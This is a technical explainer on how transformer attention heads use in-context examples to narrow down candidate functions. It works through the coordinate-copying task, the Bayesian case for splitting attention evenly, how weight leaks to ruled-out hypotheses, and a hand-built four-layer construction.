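# How attention heads single out the hypotheses that fit the examples in a prompt

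## What does it mean for a transformer to identify a hypothesis from examples?

In-context learning is a trained model's ability to do a new task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. It is most familiar from large language models. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a prompt that pairs two French words with their English translations and ends with a third French word, which the model then translates. Ordinary machine learning would handle a new task by adjusting the weights over many training steps, but here any adaptation has to happen while the model processes the prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likens the examples in the prompt to a small, temporary training dataset, and one pass through the network to a learning algorithm.

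It is hard to tell whether a model learns anything from the examples in a translation prompt or only uses them to locate something from its training data. Garg and colleagues therefore set up a controlled version. They choose a class of functions, such as linear functions of 20 variables. To make a training prompt, they draw a function f from the class at random, draw some random inputs, and write out x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on. They then train a transformer from scratch to predict each label from everything before it. Each prompt uses a freshly drawn function, so remembering the function from the previous prompt doesn't help. The training loss covers every prefix of the prompt, so the model has to guess after no examples, after one, and so on up to the full length. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023) used the same set-up for functions of bits in *Understanding In-Context Learning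 in Transformers and LLMs*. They describe each sequence as a separate learning problem and say that the model acquires a learning algorithm in training.

On linear functions, the model of Garg and colleagues was nearly as accurate as least squares, the optimal method for that problem. Memorising functions from training cannot explain this result. The model was trained on about 32 million random functions, and even the best match among them would have left an expected error of around 0.2, whereas the model's error was below 0.001 when given 40 examples.

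The work on attention patterns starts from a much smaller problem, with only five possible functions, all of which appear repeatedly in training. The model can store all five in its weights, so "learning" in this setting only means using the examples to select the function that applies.

### Tokens, layers and attention heads

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or part of a word; in the experiments on simple functions, it is usually a number or a list of numbers. The model converts each token into a vector that also encodes the token's position in the sequence. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, with each layer adding its output to the vector at every position. This running vector is called the residual stream, and the model computes its prediction from it after the last layer.

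A layer has two parts, an attention block and a small feed-forward network. Only the attention block moves information from one position to another, while the feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately, as *Transformers with Signatures* (2026) explains. The attention block consists of one or more heads. For the token at the current position, a head computes a query vector. For that token and each earlier one it computes a key vector. The inner product of the query with a key, divided by a constant, is the attention score for that pair of tokens. (Later tokens are off limits, since otherwise the model could copy the answer it is supposed to predict.) The softmax function then turns the scores s₁, …, sₙ into attention weights:

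weight on token j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

These weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. For each token, the head also computes a value vector, which is the content it can copy from that token. It multiplies each value vector by the token's attention weight and adds up the results. After some further processing, the sum goes into the residual stream at the current position.

Under this formula, equal scores always give equal weights, but a token gets a weight near zero only if its score is well below the highest ones. For example, five tokens with scores 0, 0, 5, 5 and 5 get weights of about 0.002, 0.002, 0.332, 0.332 and 0.332. So a head can split its attention almost evenly among three tokens if their scores are nearly the same and well above the others.

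### Version spaces and identifiability

A hypothesis is a candidate for the function that produced the labels, and the hypothesis class is the set of all candidates that a task allows. The version space is the set of hypotheses in the class that agree with every example seen so far. Mitchell (1977) applied the idea in *Version Spaces* to a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy, where each new training example eliminated the candidate rules that conflicted with it. For a small class, this is easy to do by hand, by listing all the hypotheses and, after each example, crossing out those that give the wrong label.

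Examples can only remove candidates, so the version space never grows, and the order of the examples doesn't affect which candidates remain at the end. The true function stays in the version space as long as it belongs to the class and the labels contain no errors. A single wrong label would remove it permanently, so noisy data call for a method that lowers a candidate's weight instead of removing it.

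The true function is identifiable when it is the only member of the version space. This depends only on the examples and the function class, so we can check it without looking at a model. Bhattamishra and colleagues use the older term "teaching sequence" for a series of examples that is consistent with exactly one function in the class. They found that transformers trained on prompts that open with such a sequence predicted every later label correctly on all five of the function classes they tried.

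A model can label a new input correctly without having identified the hypothesis, because several hypotheses that fit the examples may give that input the same label. *In-Context Learning with Hypothesis-Class Guidance* (Lin, Bharti and Lee, 2025) distinguishes label prediction, in which the model receives examples and a new input and outputs the label, from hypothesis identification, in which it receives the examples and outputs the hypothesis itself. The paper trains models on both tasks. Most work on in-context learning of functions, including the work on attention heads, trains only on label prediction, so training does not directly reward the model for naming the function. Saying that such a model identifies a hypothesis therefore means that some quantity inside the network separates the hypotheses that still fit the examples from those that do not, and singles out the true one when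 the examples allow it.

### The coordinate-copying task

In *A Mechanism for Sample-Efficient In-Context Learning for Sparse Retrieval Tasks*, Abernethy, Marinov and colleagues (2023) studied a task in which such a quantity is easy to look for. Each input is a list of five numbers, and its label is a copy of one of them. The position of the copied number is fixed within a prompt but changes at random between prompts. The hypothesis class therefore has five members, "copy coordinate 1" through "copy coordinate 5". Abernethy and colleagues call this task 1-sparse tokenized regression. It is 1-sparse because the label depends on one coordinate (in the general version, the label is the sum of s coordinates), and tokenized because each coordinate gets its own token.

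An example therefore takes up six tokens, five for the coordinates and one for the label. The model predicts the label at the fifth coordinate's token, called the prediction token, where the whole input is available but the label is not. Counting from 0, the prediction tokens are numbers 4, 10, 16 and so on, and the label tokens are numbers 5, 11, 17 and so on.

How the input is split into tokens affects what attention can show. Garg and colleagues fed each input to the model as a single token, so a head could not attend to one coordinate and ignore the others. With one token per coordinate, a head at the prediction token can apply the hypothesis "copy coordinate 3" by putting all its weight on the third coordinate of the current input and copying its value. Each hypothesis has a position in the prompt, so an observer can compare the head's weights on the five positions with the version space.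 The task is unusual in this way, because most functions that people care about, such as a linear function of 20 variables, have no token that stands for them.

A small running example shows how the version space develops. Every entry is +1 or −1, and the true coordinate is 3.

| Example | Input | Label | Coordinates equal to the label | Version space afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, −1, −1, −1) | −1 | 3, 4, 5 | {3, 4, 5} |
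| 2 | (−1, 1, 1, −1, 1) | 1 | 2, 3, 5 | {3, 5} |
| 3 | (1, −1, 1, 1, −1) | 1 | 1, 3, 4 | {3} |

Example 1 comes from a sequence that Abernethy and colleagues used to test a trained model. Their paper prints the second entry as 2, evidently a misprint for 1. Examples 2 and 3 are illustrative.

Coordinate 2 equals the label in example 2, but it is not in the version space because example 1 has already ruled it out. The same is true of coordinates 1 and 4 in example 3. Neither example alone gives the right version space. A model that tracks the version space has to combine evidence from all the labels so far before the prediction token of the next input, where it uses the result.

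After the model has read example 1 and the input of example 2, but not its label, the remaining candidates are coordinates 3, 4 and 5, which sit at tokens 8, 9 and 10. Token 10 is also the prediction token, so a head may have to give weight to its own position. The entries at the three tokens are 1, −1 and 1. Because these entries differ, no method could determine the label with certainty. A head that gave each token a weight of one third could copy their average, 1/3, which is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. If the input had been (−1, 1, 1, 1, 1), all three entries would have been 1, and the model could have predicted a label of 1 with certainty even though the true coordinate was still unidentifiable.

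### How quickly the examples settle the matter

The speed at which the version space shrinks follows from a short calculation. Suppose that each entry is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of all the others. In any one example, a wrong coordinate then equals the label with probability 1/2. It survives i examples only if it equals the label in every one of them, which has probability 2⁻ⁱ. There are four wrong coordinates, and their entries are independent, so the probability that none of them survives is

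P(identifiable after i examples) = (1 − 2⁻ⁱ)⁴

The average size of the version space is 1 + 4 × 2⁻ⁱ, with the 1 standing for the true coordinate, which always survives.

| Examples seen | Average size of version space | Probability that the truth is identifiable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.77 |

One example can be enough to identify the true coordinate. The input (1, 1, −1, 1, 1) with label −1 leaves only coordinate 3, but a random example has only a 1 in 16 chance of isolating the true coordinate. On average it takes about 3.5 examples, so the running example, with three, is fairly typical. In a prompt of five examples, the model makes its last prediction after seeing four labels. In about 23% of such prompts, those four labeled examples don't identify the true coordinate, so an error on the last prediction would not be evidence against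 the model.

With m coordinates instead of five, the exponent 4 becomes m − 1. As Abernethy and colleagues note, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of m, so doubling the number of coordinates requires roughly one more example. The truth is identifiable with 95% probability after 7 examples for five coordinates and after 15 for a thousand.

All of this depends on the entries being +1 or −1, which forces many coordinates to share a value. Abernethy and colleagues also used Gaussian inputs, whose entries are real numbers drawn independently from a bell curve. Two such numbers are equal with probability zero, so the first label almost surely matches exactly one coordinate, and a single example reduces the version space from five members to one. A model with limited precision faces a slightly harder problem, since a wrong coordinate falls within 0.01 of the label about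 0.6% of the time. Gaussian inputs can therefore show whether a head finds the right coordinate, but they show almost nothing about what it does while two or three candidates remain. Inputs of +1 and −1 are more informative about that stage and show the pattern in question most clearly.

At the prediction token, a late attention head divides its weight evenly among the tokens of the current input whose coordinates are still in the version space. Once the examples rule out every coordinate except the true one, the head puts all its weight on that coordinate's token.

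## Why is it best to spread weight evenly until the function is known?

On the coordinate-copying task, splitting the weight evenly over the surviving coordinates gives the lowest average error any method can achieve. The proof uses only Bayes' rule and some short algebra.

### From version space to posterior

Before any examples, each hypothesis has a prior probability, which is how often it is the true one across prompts. In this task all five coordinates are equally common, so each has a prior of 1/5. The posterior is the probability of each hypothesis after the examples, and Bayes' rule gives it:

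posterior of h = (prior of h × probability of the labels if h is true) / (the same product, summed over all hypotheses)

If the labels contain no errors, their probability is 1 under a hypothesis that fits every example and 0 under any other, so the hypotheses that don't fit get a posterior of 0. If v hypotheses remain, each gets a posterior of (1/5) / (v/5) = 1/v. In the running example, coordinates 3, 4 and 5 each have a posterior of 1/3 after example 1, coordinates 3 and 5 each have 1/2 after example 2, and coordinate 3 has 1 after example 3.

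The next input does not change these probabilities until its label arrives, because its entries are random and unrelated to the true coordinate. The even split is right only because training used all coordinates equally often, which makes the prior uniform. If coordinate 3 were the true one four times as often as coordinate 5, the posterior after example 2 would be 0.8 for coordinate 3 and 0.2 for coordinate 5.

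### The best guess under squared error

Suppose that the model outputs a number and its loss is the squared difference from the label. Write Y for the unknown label, a for the guess and μ for the posterior mean, which is the average of Y weighted by the posterior. Then

E[(Y − a)²] = E[(Y − μ)²] + (μ − a)²

The cross term is missing because Y − μ averages to zero. The first term on the right doesn't depend on the guess, and the second is zero only when a = μ, so the posterior mean is the best guess. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) splits the error of any in-context learner this way. The paper calls the first term the posterior variance and the second, averaged over prompts, the Bayes gap. More training can reduce only the Bayes gap.

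If "copy coordinate j" is true, the label equals entry j of the current input. The posterior mean is therefore the plain average of the entries at the surviving coordinates. A head that splits its weight evenly over the surviving tokens can copy exactly this average. For the running example, the best guesses are:

| Before label | Surviving coordinates | Their entries in the current input | Best guess | Expected squared error |
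|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 1, −1, −1, −1 | −1/5 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 1, −1, 1 | 1/3 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 3, 5 | 1, −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | the entry itself | exact | 0 |

Before label 3, guessing 0 gives an expected squared error of 1, even though every label is +1 or −1 and the guess is certain to be wrong. A model that picked one of the two surviving hypotheses would be off by 2 half the time, for an expected squared error of 2. The expected error rises between labels 2 and 3, although the version space shrinks, because the two remaining hypotheses happen to disagree on the third input.

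When v hypotheses fit the examples, the smallest possible error, averaged over random inputs, is 1 − 1/v. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) derives the same expression for a related task, in which the label depends on one token and nothing reveals which. Because v varies between prompts, we also average over v. For the coordinate-copying task, this gives a smallest possible error of 0.80 before any examples, then 0.61, 0.39, 0.22 and 0.12 after one to four examples. A trained model whose loss matches these values is doing as well as possible, even though its loss is not zero.

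The same set-up shows what an uneven split costs. Suppose that a head chooses weights w₁, …, w₅ for the five coordinates without regard to the entries in the current input, and let p₁, …, p₅ be the posterior. For independent entries of +1 and −1, the expected squared error is

(1 − 1/v) + (w₁ − p₁)² + … + (w₅ − p₅)²

The extra loss is the squared distance between the attention weights and the posterior. When two equally likely hypotheses still fit the examples, the minimum average loss is 0.5. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 add 0.08 to that minimum, and putting all the weight on one hypothesis adds 0.5. Only an even split reaches the minimum on average. On a particular input, though, quite different weights can give the same output, which limits what we can conclude from an attention pattern.

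### Models that output probabilities

Language models output a probability for every possible next token instead of a single number. Their usual training loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual label. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, state the matching result as a theorem. For a finite set of hypotheses h, examples c and a new input x, the distribution with the lowest expected loss is

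q(y | x, c) = Σₕ p(y | x, h) × p(h | c)

Statisticians call this the posterior predictive distribution. It averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighting each by its posterior probability p(h | c).

To prove it, fix the examples and the new input, and let p(y) be the true probability of label y given both. The expected loss of a model that outputs q is −Σ p(y) log q(y). This equals the entropy of p, which the model cannot change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p, which is never negative and is zero only when q = p. The best output is therefore p, and splitting p(y) by hypothesis gives the formula above. This holds for each context, so outputting p also minimizes the average loss over all contexts.

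In the running example, the best probability to assign to a label of 1 is 2/3 before label 2 and 1/2 before label 3. After label 3, the model can predict labels with certainty. Spreading attention evenly gives the same probabilities, because the total weight on tokens that hold a 1 equals the probability that the label is 1.

The theorem describes the optimum for unlimited training data and a model that can represent any function. It specifies the best output but not how a network computes it. Agarwal and colleagues note that the result does not depend on the architecture and does not show whether a given architecture can learn the optimal function. The posterior is over the hypotheses in the task, not over the network's weights.

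Wakayama and Suzuki's own model shows that the optimum determines little about the mechanism. They study a simplified transformer that encodes each example separately, takes a plain average of the codes and passes the result to a feed-forward network. Its attention is uniform by design, so it cannot single out a coordinate. They still prove that, for a broad class of regression tasks, the model's predictions approach the posterior mean as training data and model size grow.

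Matching outputs are therefore weak evidence about attention. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) reports that, for a transformer trained on a mixture of two families of linear functions, the model's errors agreed with those of the posterior mean for the mixture at every prompt length. This is good evidence about what the model predicts, but many different internal computations could produce the same predictions.

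### Softmax as Bayes' rule

The reason to look for the posterior in attention weights in particular is that the softmax function and Bayes' rule have the same form. Give each hypothesis the score

s(h) = log prior of h + Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, h)

where the sum runs over the examples. Exponentiating the score turns the sum of logarithms back into a product, namely the prior times the probability of all the labels under h. The softmax then divides by the total over all hypotheses, which completes Bayes' rule. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, because it cancels. With a uniform prior, the log prior is such a constant, so only the evidence from the examples matters. Working out that evidence is a job for earlier layers.

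Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, gives two conditions for the head's output to be the posterior mean. The weights must equal the posterior, and each value vector must equal the average of the target quantity under its hypothesis. In the coordinate-copying task, the second condition means that the value vectors carry the entries.

Chedid also proves that standard attention weights always equal the posterior in some probabilistic model, because for any set of keys, some prior makes the two equal. Calling a head's weights "a posterior" is therefore informative only if they match the posterior of the task that generated the prompt.

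Duranthon and colleagues study a task in which this form makes a measurable difference. In the full version of the task, the relevant token tends to have a large component along a hidden direction, so the input contains some evidence about which token matters. The posterior probability of each position is then proportional to the exponential of a constant times that component. A softmax head can reproduce these probabilities exactly, and they prove that it reaches the lowest possible error. Linear attention cannot reproduce them, since it uses the scores themselves as weights without exponentiating or normalizing them.

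For softmax to equal Bayes' rule, one hypothesis must also hold for the whole prompt. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) studies sequences in which the relevant position is drawn at random at every step. For these sequences, a softmax over summed evidence is only a first-order approximation to the Bayesian answer.

### When labels can be wrong

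Suppose now that noise flips each label with probability 0.1. A hypothesis that agrees with a label gives it probability 0.9, and one that disagrees gives it probability 0.1. Relative to a hypothesis that agrees, each mismatch therefore multiplies a hypothesis's weight by 1/9. The three examples of the running example now give:

| Coordinate | Mismatches after 2 examples | Posterior | Mismatches after 3 examples | Posterior |
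|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.006 | 2 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.050 | 2 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.448 | 0 | 0.802 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.050 | 1 | 0.089 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.448 | 1 | 0.089 |

With noisy labels, the best weights are no longer even, and no coordinate is ruled out. Three examples were enough to identify the true coordinate in the noiseless case, but here they leave about 20% of the probability on the wrong coordinates. The benefit is that a wrong label no longer eliminates the true coordinate. If noise flips one label, the true coordinate's probability falls by a factor of 9 relative to that of a wrong coordinate that matches the flipped label. It regains that factor at the next example where the true coordinate matches the label and the wrong one doesn't.

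The head's output also needs a small correction. If the true coordinate holds x, the label is x with probability 0.9 and −x with probability 0.1, so its average is 0.8x. The best guess is therefore 0.8 times the weighted average of the entries, which the head would output if its value vectors carried 0.8 times each entry.

A mismatch lowers the score by log 9, or about 2.2. For a general flip rate ε, the penalty is log((1 − ε)/ε), which grows without limit as the labels become more reliable. Perfect labels would require an infinite penalty, which no network can produce.

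### How much weight leaks to ruled-out hypotheses

Since the scores are finite, a head always leaves some weight on hypotheses that the examples have ruled out. Suppose that v of the m candidates survive with equal scores, and that the others all score lower by a gap D. Each survivor contributes 1 to the softmax total, on a common scale, and each of the others contributes e^−D. The share of the weight that leaks to the ruled-out hypotheses is

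leak = (m − v)e^−D / (v + (m − v)e^−D)

The leak is largest when only the true function remains. With five candidates and one survivor, it is about 0.60 for a gap of 1 and 0.03 for a gap of 5. By the formula for uneven weights, the larger leak adds about 0.44 to the expected squared error and the smaller adds less than 0.001.

In a real prompt, the five coordinates of the current input are not the only competitors. A head at the fifth prediction token can also attend to every token of the earlier examples, which makes 29 tokens in all. For a single survivor, the leak is:

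| Tokens competing | Gap of 1 | Gap of 5 | Gap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.0002 |
| 29 | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.87 | 0.04 |

To keep the leak constant, the gap has to grow with the logarithm of the number of competitors. Each doubling of that number adds log 2, or about 0.7, to the gap. Keeping the leak at 5% requires a gap of about 4.3 with five tokens, 6.3 with 29 and 9.9 with a thousand.

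A trained network can't increase the gap indefinitely. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove that attention scores are bounded in any standard transformer with a finite vocabulary, so the attention weight on each token must fall towards zero as the number of tokens grows. The bound depends on the size of the network's parameters, so sharper attention requires larger parameters, which encourage overfitting. For a prompt of about 4,000 tokens, they measured the difference between the highest and lowest scores in each head of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. The average was 5.7, which would let a head put at most about 7% of its attention weight on one token. The largest was 14.8, enough for a head to put almost all of its attention weight on one token.

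Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) derive the one-survivor formula as a lower bound on the weight of the correct token in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*. They trained a single head on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens to copy the second-to-last token. Its accuracy fell from 100% at 12 tokens to 83% at 48, although its attention still peaked on the correct token. The bound held but was loose, because most of the wrong tokens scored well below the highest-scoring wrong one.

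How fast the gap must grow therefore depends on how the competitors' scores are distributed. Earlier work had proposed multiplying the scores by factors ranging from the square root of log n to the square of log n, where n is the number of tokens. In *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, Hayase and Karakida (2026) trace the disagreement to different assumptions about how many competitors score close to the top. When all competitors are the same distance below the top score, as in the leak formula, the required multiplier is log n divided by that distance.

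The leak can be severe in practice. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to find the relevant document among 256 in its prompt, then tested it on larger collections. As the collection grew from 500 to 10,000 documents, the relevant document's share of one attention layer's output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. This happened partly because more documents were competing and partly because the relevant document's own score fell. Multiplying the model's scores by a factor proportional to log n recovered much of the lost accuracy, and on one benchmark with 10,000 documents it raised accuracy from 0.2% to about 17%.

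Multiplying the scores suppresses the ruled-out coordinates more strongly, but it also magnifies small differences among the hypotheses that survive. Two survivors whose scores differ by 0.1 get weights of 0.52 and 0.48. If the head multiplied all its scores by ten, they would get 0.73 and 0.27. The larger the multiplier, the more closely the survivors' scores have to agree to keep their weights nearly even.

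## How can attention layers work out which hypotheses still fit?

Four attention layers with one head each can track the version space of the coordinate-copying task and apply the result to the next input. Abernethy and colleagues show this by choosing the weights by hand. Researchers often build transformers this way to find out what the architecture can compute. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects standard parts for them, such as a head that averages all earlier tokens and a head that looks up the token at a given index.

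A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them, and other weights may produce the same result. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) gives a construction for a related task and notes that many different query and key matrices produce the same attention pattern.

The four layers divide the work as follows:

| Layer | Token that attends | Tokens it attends to | Result |
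|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each label token | The coordinates of its own example | A weight for each coordinate, higher if it matches the label |
| 2 | Each label token | All label tokens so far | The average of these weights, from which the feed-forward network picks the top coordinate |
| 3 | Each coordinate of the next input | The latest label token and itself | A flag on the chosen coordinate |
| 4 | The prediction token | The flagged coordinate | A copy of its entry |

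### Comparing a label with its own example

The first layer has to detect which entries equal the label. It does so through the embeddings, which are the vectors that the model assigns to tokens before the first layer. Write ⟨a, b⟩ for the inner product of the embeddings of the numbers a and b. Abernethy and colleagues assume that, for some small tolerance ε and some constant τ ≥ 1:

- ⟨a, a⟩ = 1 for every number a
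- ⟨a, b⟩ lies strictly between −1/(2τ) and 1/(2τ) if a and b differ by at least ε
- ⟨a, b⟩ is at least 0 if a and b differ by at most ε

Equal numbers therefore have an inner product of 1, and clearly different numbers have one below 1/2. One way to satisfy the assumption is to divide the range of values into buckets of width ε and give each bucket its own direction, orthogonal to the others. This takes about 1/ε dimensions for a range of length 1. Random directions reduce this to roughly τ² dimensions, because the embeddings only need to be nearly orthogonal. Entries of +1 and −1 need two orthogonal vectors.

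The label token of example i then gives coordinate j of the same example the weight

weight on coordinate j = exp(⟨yᵢ, xᵢⱼ⟩) / (exp(⟨yᵢ, yᵢ⟩) + Σₖ exp(⟨yᵢ, xᵢₖ⟩))

The first term in the denominator appears because the label token also attends to itself. The head excludes all other tokens by their position. In the 2023 version of the paper, this requires attention scores of minus infinity. In the version published in 2024, Abernethy and colleagues use finite weights, which leave a small amount of attention on the excluded tokens. The largest of these weights grow only with the logarithm of the prompt length.

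The value vectors let the head write these attention weights into the label token, where later layers can use them. The value vector of coordinate j contains m slots, with a 1 in slot j and 0 everywhere else. The head adds up the value vectors in proportion to their weights, so slot j of the result holds the weight on coordinate j. The label token now carries a score for each hypothesis. These scores are no longer tied to particular tokens, so the model can compare them with scores from other examples.

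In the running example, each of the three labels matches three of the five coordinates. With orthogonal embeddings, the denominator is 4e + 2, because the three matching coordinates and the label token itself contribute e each and the two mismatches contribute 1 each. Each matching coordinate gets a weight of e/(4e + 2) ≈ 0.211 and each mismatch gets 1/(4e + 2) ≈ 0.078. The published version leaves out the label token's own term, which raises the weights to 0.268 and 0.098. In both versions a match gets only e ≈ 2.7 times the weight of a mismatch, so this layer is far from isolating the matching coordinates.

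The paper's first lemma puts a lower bound on the difference. The true coordinate's weight exceeds that of any coordinate that differs from the label by more than ε, and the gap is at least

e / (4(m + 1))

For five coordinates, this is 0.113, and the gap in the running example is 0.133. The stated bound is too strong in general. If four coordinates match and the fifth has an inner product of almost 1/2 with the label, the assumption holds but the gap is only 0.070. The proof supports a bound of 1/(4(m + 1)), or 0.042 for five coordinates, and the appendix of the published version gives this smaller bound. The rest of the argument still holds because it only needs some positive gap.

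### Combining the examples

In the second layer, each label token attends equally to all the label tokens so far, including itself. After i examples, each gets a weight of 1/i, so the output is the average of their lists. For the running example, the averages are:

| After example | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 | Coordinate 4 | Coordinate 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0.211 |
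| 2 | 0.078 | 0.144 | 0.211 | 0.144 | 0.211 |
| 3 | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.211 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

Coordinates 3, 4 and 5 have the largest averages after one example, 3 and 5 after two, and only 3 after three. These sets are exactly the version spaces, and the same holds for any prompt with entries of +1 and −1. The true coordinate equals the label in every example, which gives it an inner product of 1, the highest possible, so no other coordinate can get more weight in any example. Any other coordinate that has matched every label ties with it. A coordinate that has missed even one label has a lower average, and later examples can narrow the difference but never remove it.

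The averages contain more information than the version space. After three examples, coordinates 4 and 5 have one mismatch each and score higher than coordinates 1 and 2, which have two. If a label were wrong, the true coordinate would lose some of its lead but could recover, which Abernethy and colleagues mention as an advantage. But the averages don't give the exact posterior for noisy labels. If label errors occur at a constant rate, Bayes' rule penalizes every mismatch equally. With the averages, the penalty depends on how many coordinates match the label in that example. It is 0.182 when only one matches and 0.118 when four do.

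The feed-forward network after the second layer then replaces the list with one that has a 1 in the slot with the highest average and 0 in the others, an operation called an argmax. Abernethy and colleagues prove that the chosen coordinate always agrees with every label so far to within ε. They add that the network breaks ties "arbitrarily but consistently".

### Applying the choice to the next input

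In the third layer, each coordinate token of the next input attends to the latest label token and to itself. Its score with itself is 1, and its score with the label token is 1 if it is the chosen coordinate and 0 otherwise. The chosen coordinate therefore gives half its attention weight to the label token, while the others give it 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27. The label token's value vector has a 2 in a spare slot, so attention puts 1 in that slot for the chosen coordinate and about 0.54 for the others. The feed-forward network turns this difference into a flag of 1 or 0.

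In the fourth layer, the prediction token attends to the flagged token and copies its entry. Suppose the fourth input in the running example is (−1, 1, −1, 1, 1). The flag is on the third token, so the model predicts −1.

The procedure counts as in-context learning because only the network's activations, not its weights, depend on which coordinate is the true one. It doesn't cover the first input of a prompt, because that input's coordinates have no earlier label to attend to.

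### One hypothesis or an even split?

The paper gives two conflicting accounts of what the last layer does while several hypotheses still fit. According to the main text, the construction implies that the last layer splits its weight uniformly over all the consistent coordinates, and Abernethy and colleagues compare this prediction with trained models. A diagram of the construction matches this account, showing a case where two hypotheses fit and the output mixes them. In the appendix, however, the argmax selects a single coordinate, so the last layer would put all its weight on that coordinate's token. The appendix also contradicts itself, because it defines the flag as marking whether a coordinate is consistent with the examples so far, which would flag all the surviving coordinates and not only the chosen one.

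If v hypotheses remain and the entries are random +1s and −1s, the earlier formula for uneven weights gives the argmax an expected squared error of 2(1 − 1/v), twice the minimum, which the even split achieves. After one example, the error averages about 1.2 for the argmax and 0.61 for the even split. Training on squared error should therefore favor the even split.

A small change to the construction produces the even split. Leave out the argmax, so that each label token keeps its full list of averages u₁, …, uₘ. In the third layer, the prediction token copies this list from the latest label token. In the fourth, it attends to the coordinates of its own input and uses the averages as scores, multiplied by a constant β:

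weight on coordinate j = exp(βuⱼ) / Σₖ exp(βuₖ)

Coordinates with equal averages get equal weights for any value of β, and a larger β pushes more of the weight onto the highest averages. With β = 100, the running example gives:

| After example | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 | Coordinate 4 | Coordinate 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.499 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
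| 3 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.977 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

This is the pattern the main text describes. The multiplier is essential because with β = 1, coordinate 3 would have a weight of only 0.21 after three examples, barely above the 0.20 it would get from a head that ignored the examples.

The small leak in the last row comes from averaging. In an example with three matches, a mismatch lowers a coordinate by 0.133, but it lowers that coordinate's average over i examples by only 0.133/i. If one hypothesis remains and the other four have a single such mismatch each, β must be about 32 times i to keep the leak at 5%. A fixed β therefore becomes too small in a long prompt where some wrong coordinate rarely disagrees with the label. Summing the lists instead of averaging them would solve this. In another part of the paper, on how a model could split a prompt into examples, Abernethy and colleagues recover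 a sum by using feed-forward layers to multiply an average by the number of tokens.

In *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024) distinguish unique-hard attention, which puts all the weight on one top-scoring token, from average-hard attention, which divides the weight equally among all tokens tied for the top score. They prove that softmax approximates average-hard attention if the scores are multiplied by a number large enough for the gap between the top score and the rest. To make softmax pick one of several tied tokens, they have to add a small position-dependent term to the scores. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) calls average-hard attention "saturated attention" and notes that it arises in the limit of very large network weights.

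By default, softmax splits its weight evenly among tied hypotheses, because any operation that treats all coordinates alike must give the same output to coordinates with the same score. Selecting one of the tied hypotheses therefore takes an extra component.

The scores tie exactly only if the matching tokens have identical embeddings. Matching tokens do when every entry is +1 or −1, but real numbers that are merely close do not. Suppose one entry equals the label, a second is close enough to have an inner product of 0.9 with it, and the other three are orthogonal to it. The first two get weights of 0.249 and 0.226 in the first layer. With β = 100, the last layer turns these into about 0.91 and 0.09, although both entries may be within the tolerance ε. This helps when copying is error-free, because the true coordinate must then match the label exactly.

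### Labels that are sums of several coordinates

In the general task, the label is the sum of s coordinates, and a hypothesis is a set of s coordinate numbers. Choosing the coordinates independently can fail. Suppose the true pair is (1, 2) and (1, 3) also fits every example so far, so coordinates 2 and 3 have always been equal. Coordinates 1, 2 and 3 then all look like parts of the label, so a model that selects two of them independently may return (2, 3). For the input (1, −1, −1), (1, 2) and (1, 3) both give the correct label, 0, but (2, 3) gives −2.

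Abernethy and colleagues avoid this with a procedure called deflation. The model chooses one coordinate, subtracts the embedding of its value from the label's embedding, and searches for the next coordinate in what remains. In the example, let p be the embedding of 1, q the embedding of −1, and p + q the embedding of the label. If the model chooses coordinate 2 first, it subtracts q, and the remainder p matches coordinate 1 but no longer matches coordinate 3. If it chooses coordinate 1 first, the remainder q matches coordinates 2 and 3, either of which completes a pair that fits.

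An attention head can do the subtraction. The label token attends equally to itself and to the coordinates it has already chosen, whose value vectors carry minus their embeddings. The feed-forward network then rescales the result, and the first two layers of the simple construction run again on the deflated label. Each round takes a fixed number of layers, so the network's depth grows in proportion to s. If τ is at least 2s, a lemma guarantees that the deflated label has an inner product of at least 3/4 with every true coordinate still to be found, and at most 1/4 with any coordinate whose entry differs from those of all the true coordinates by at least ε.

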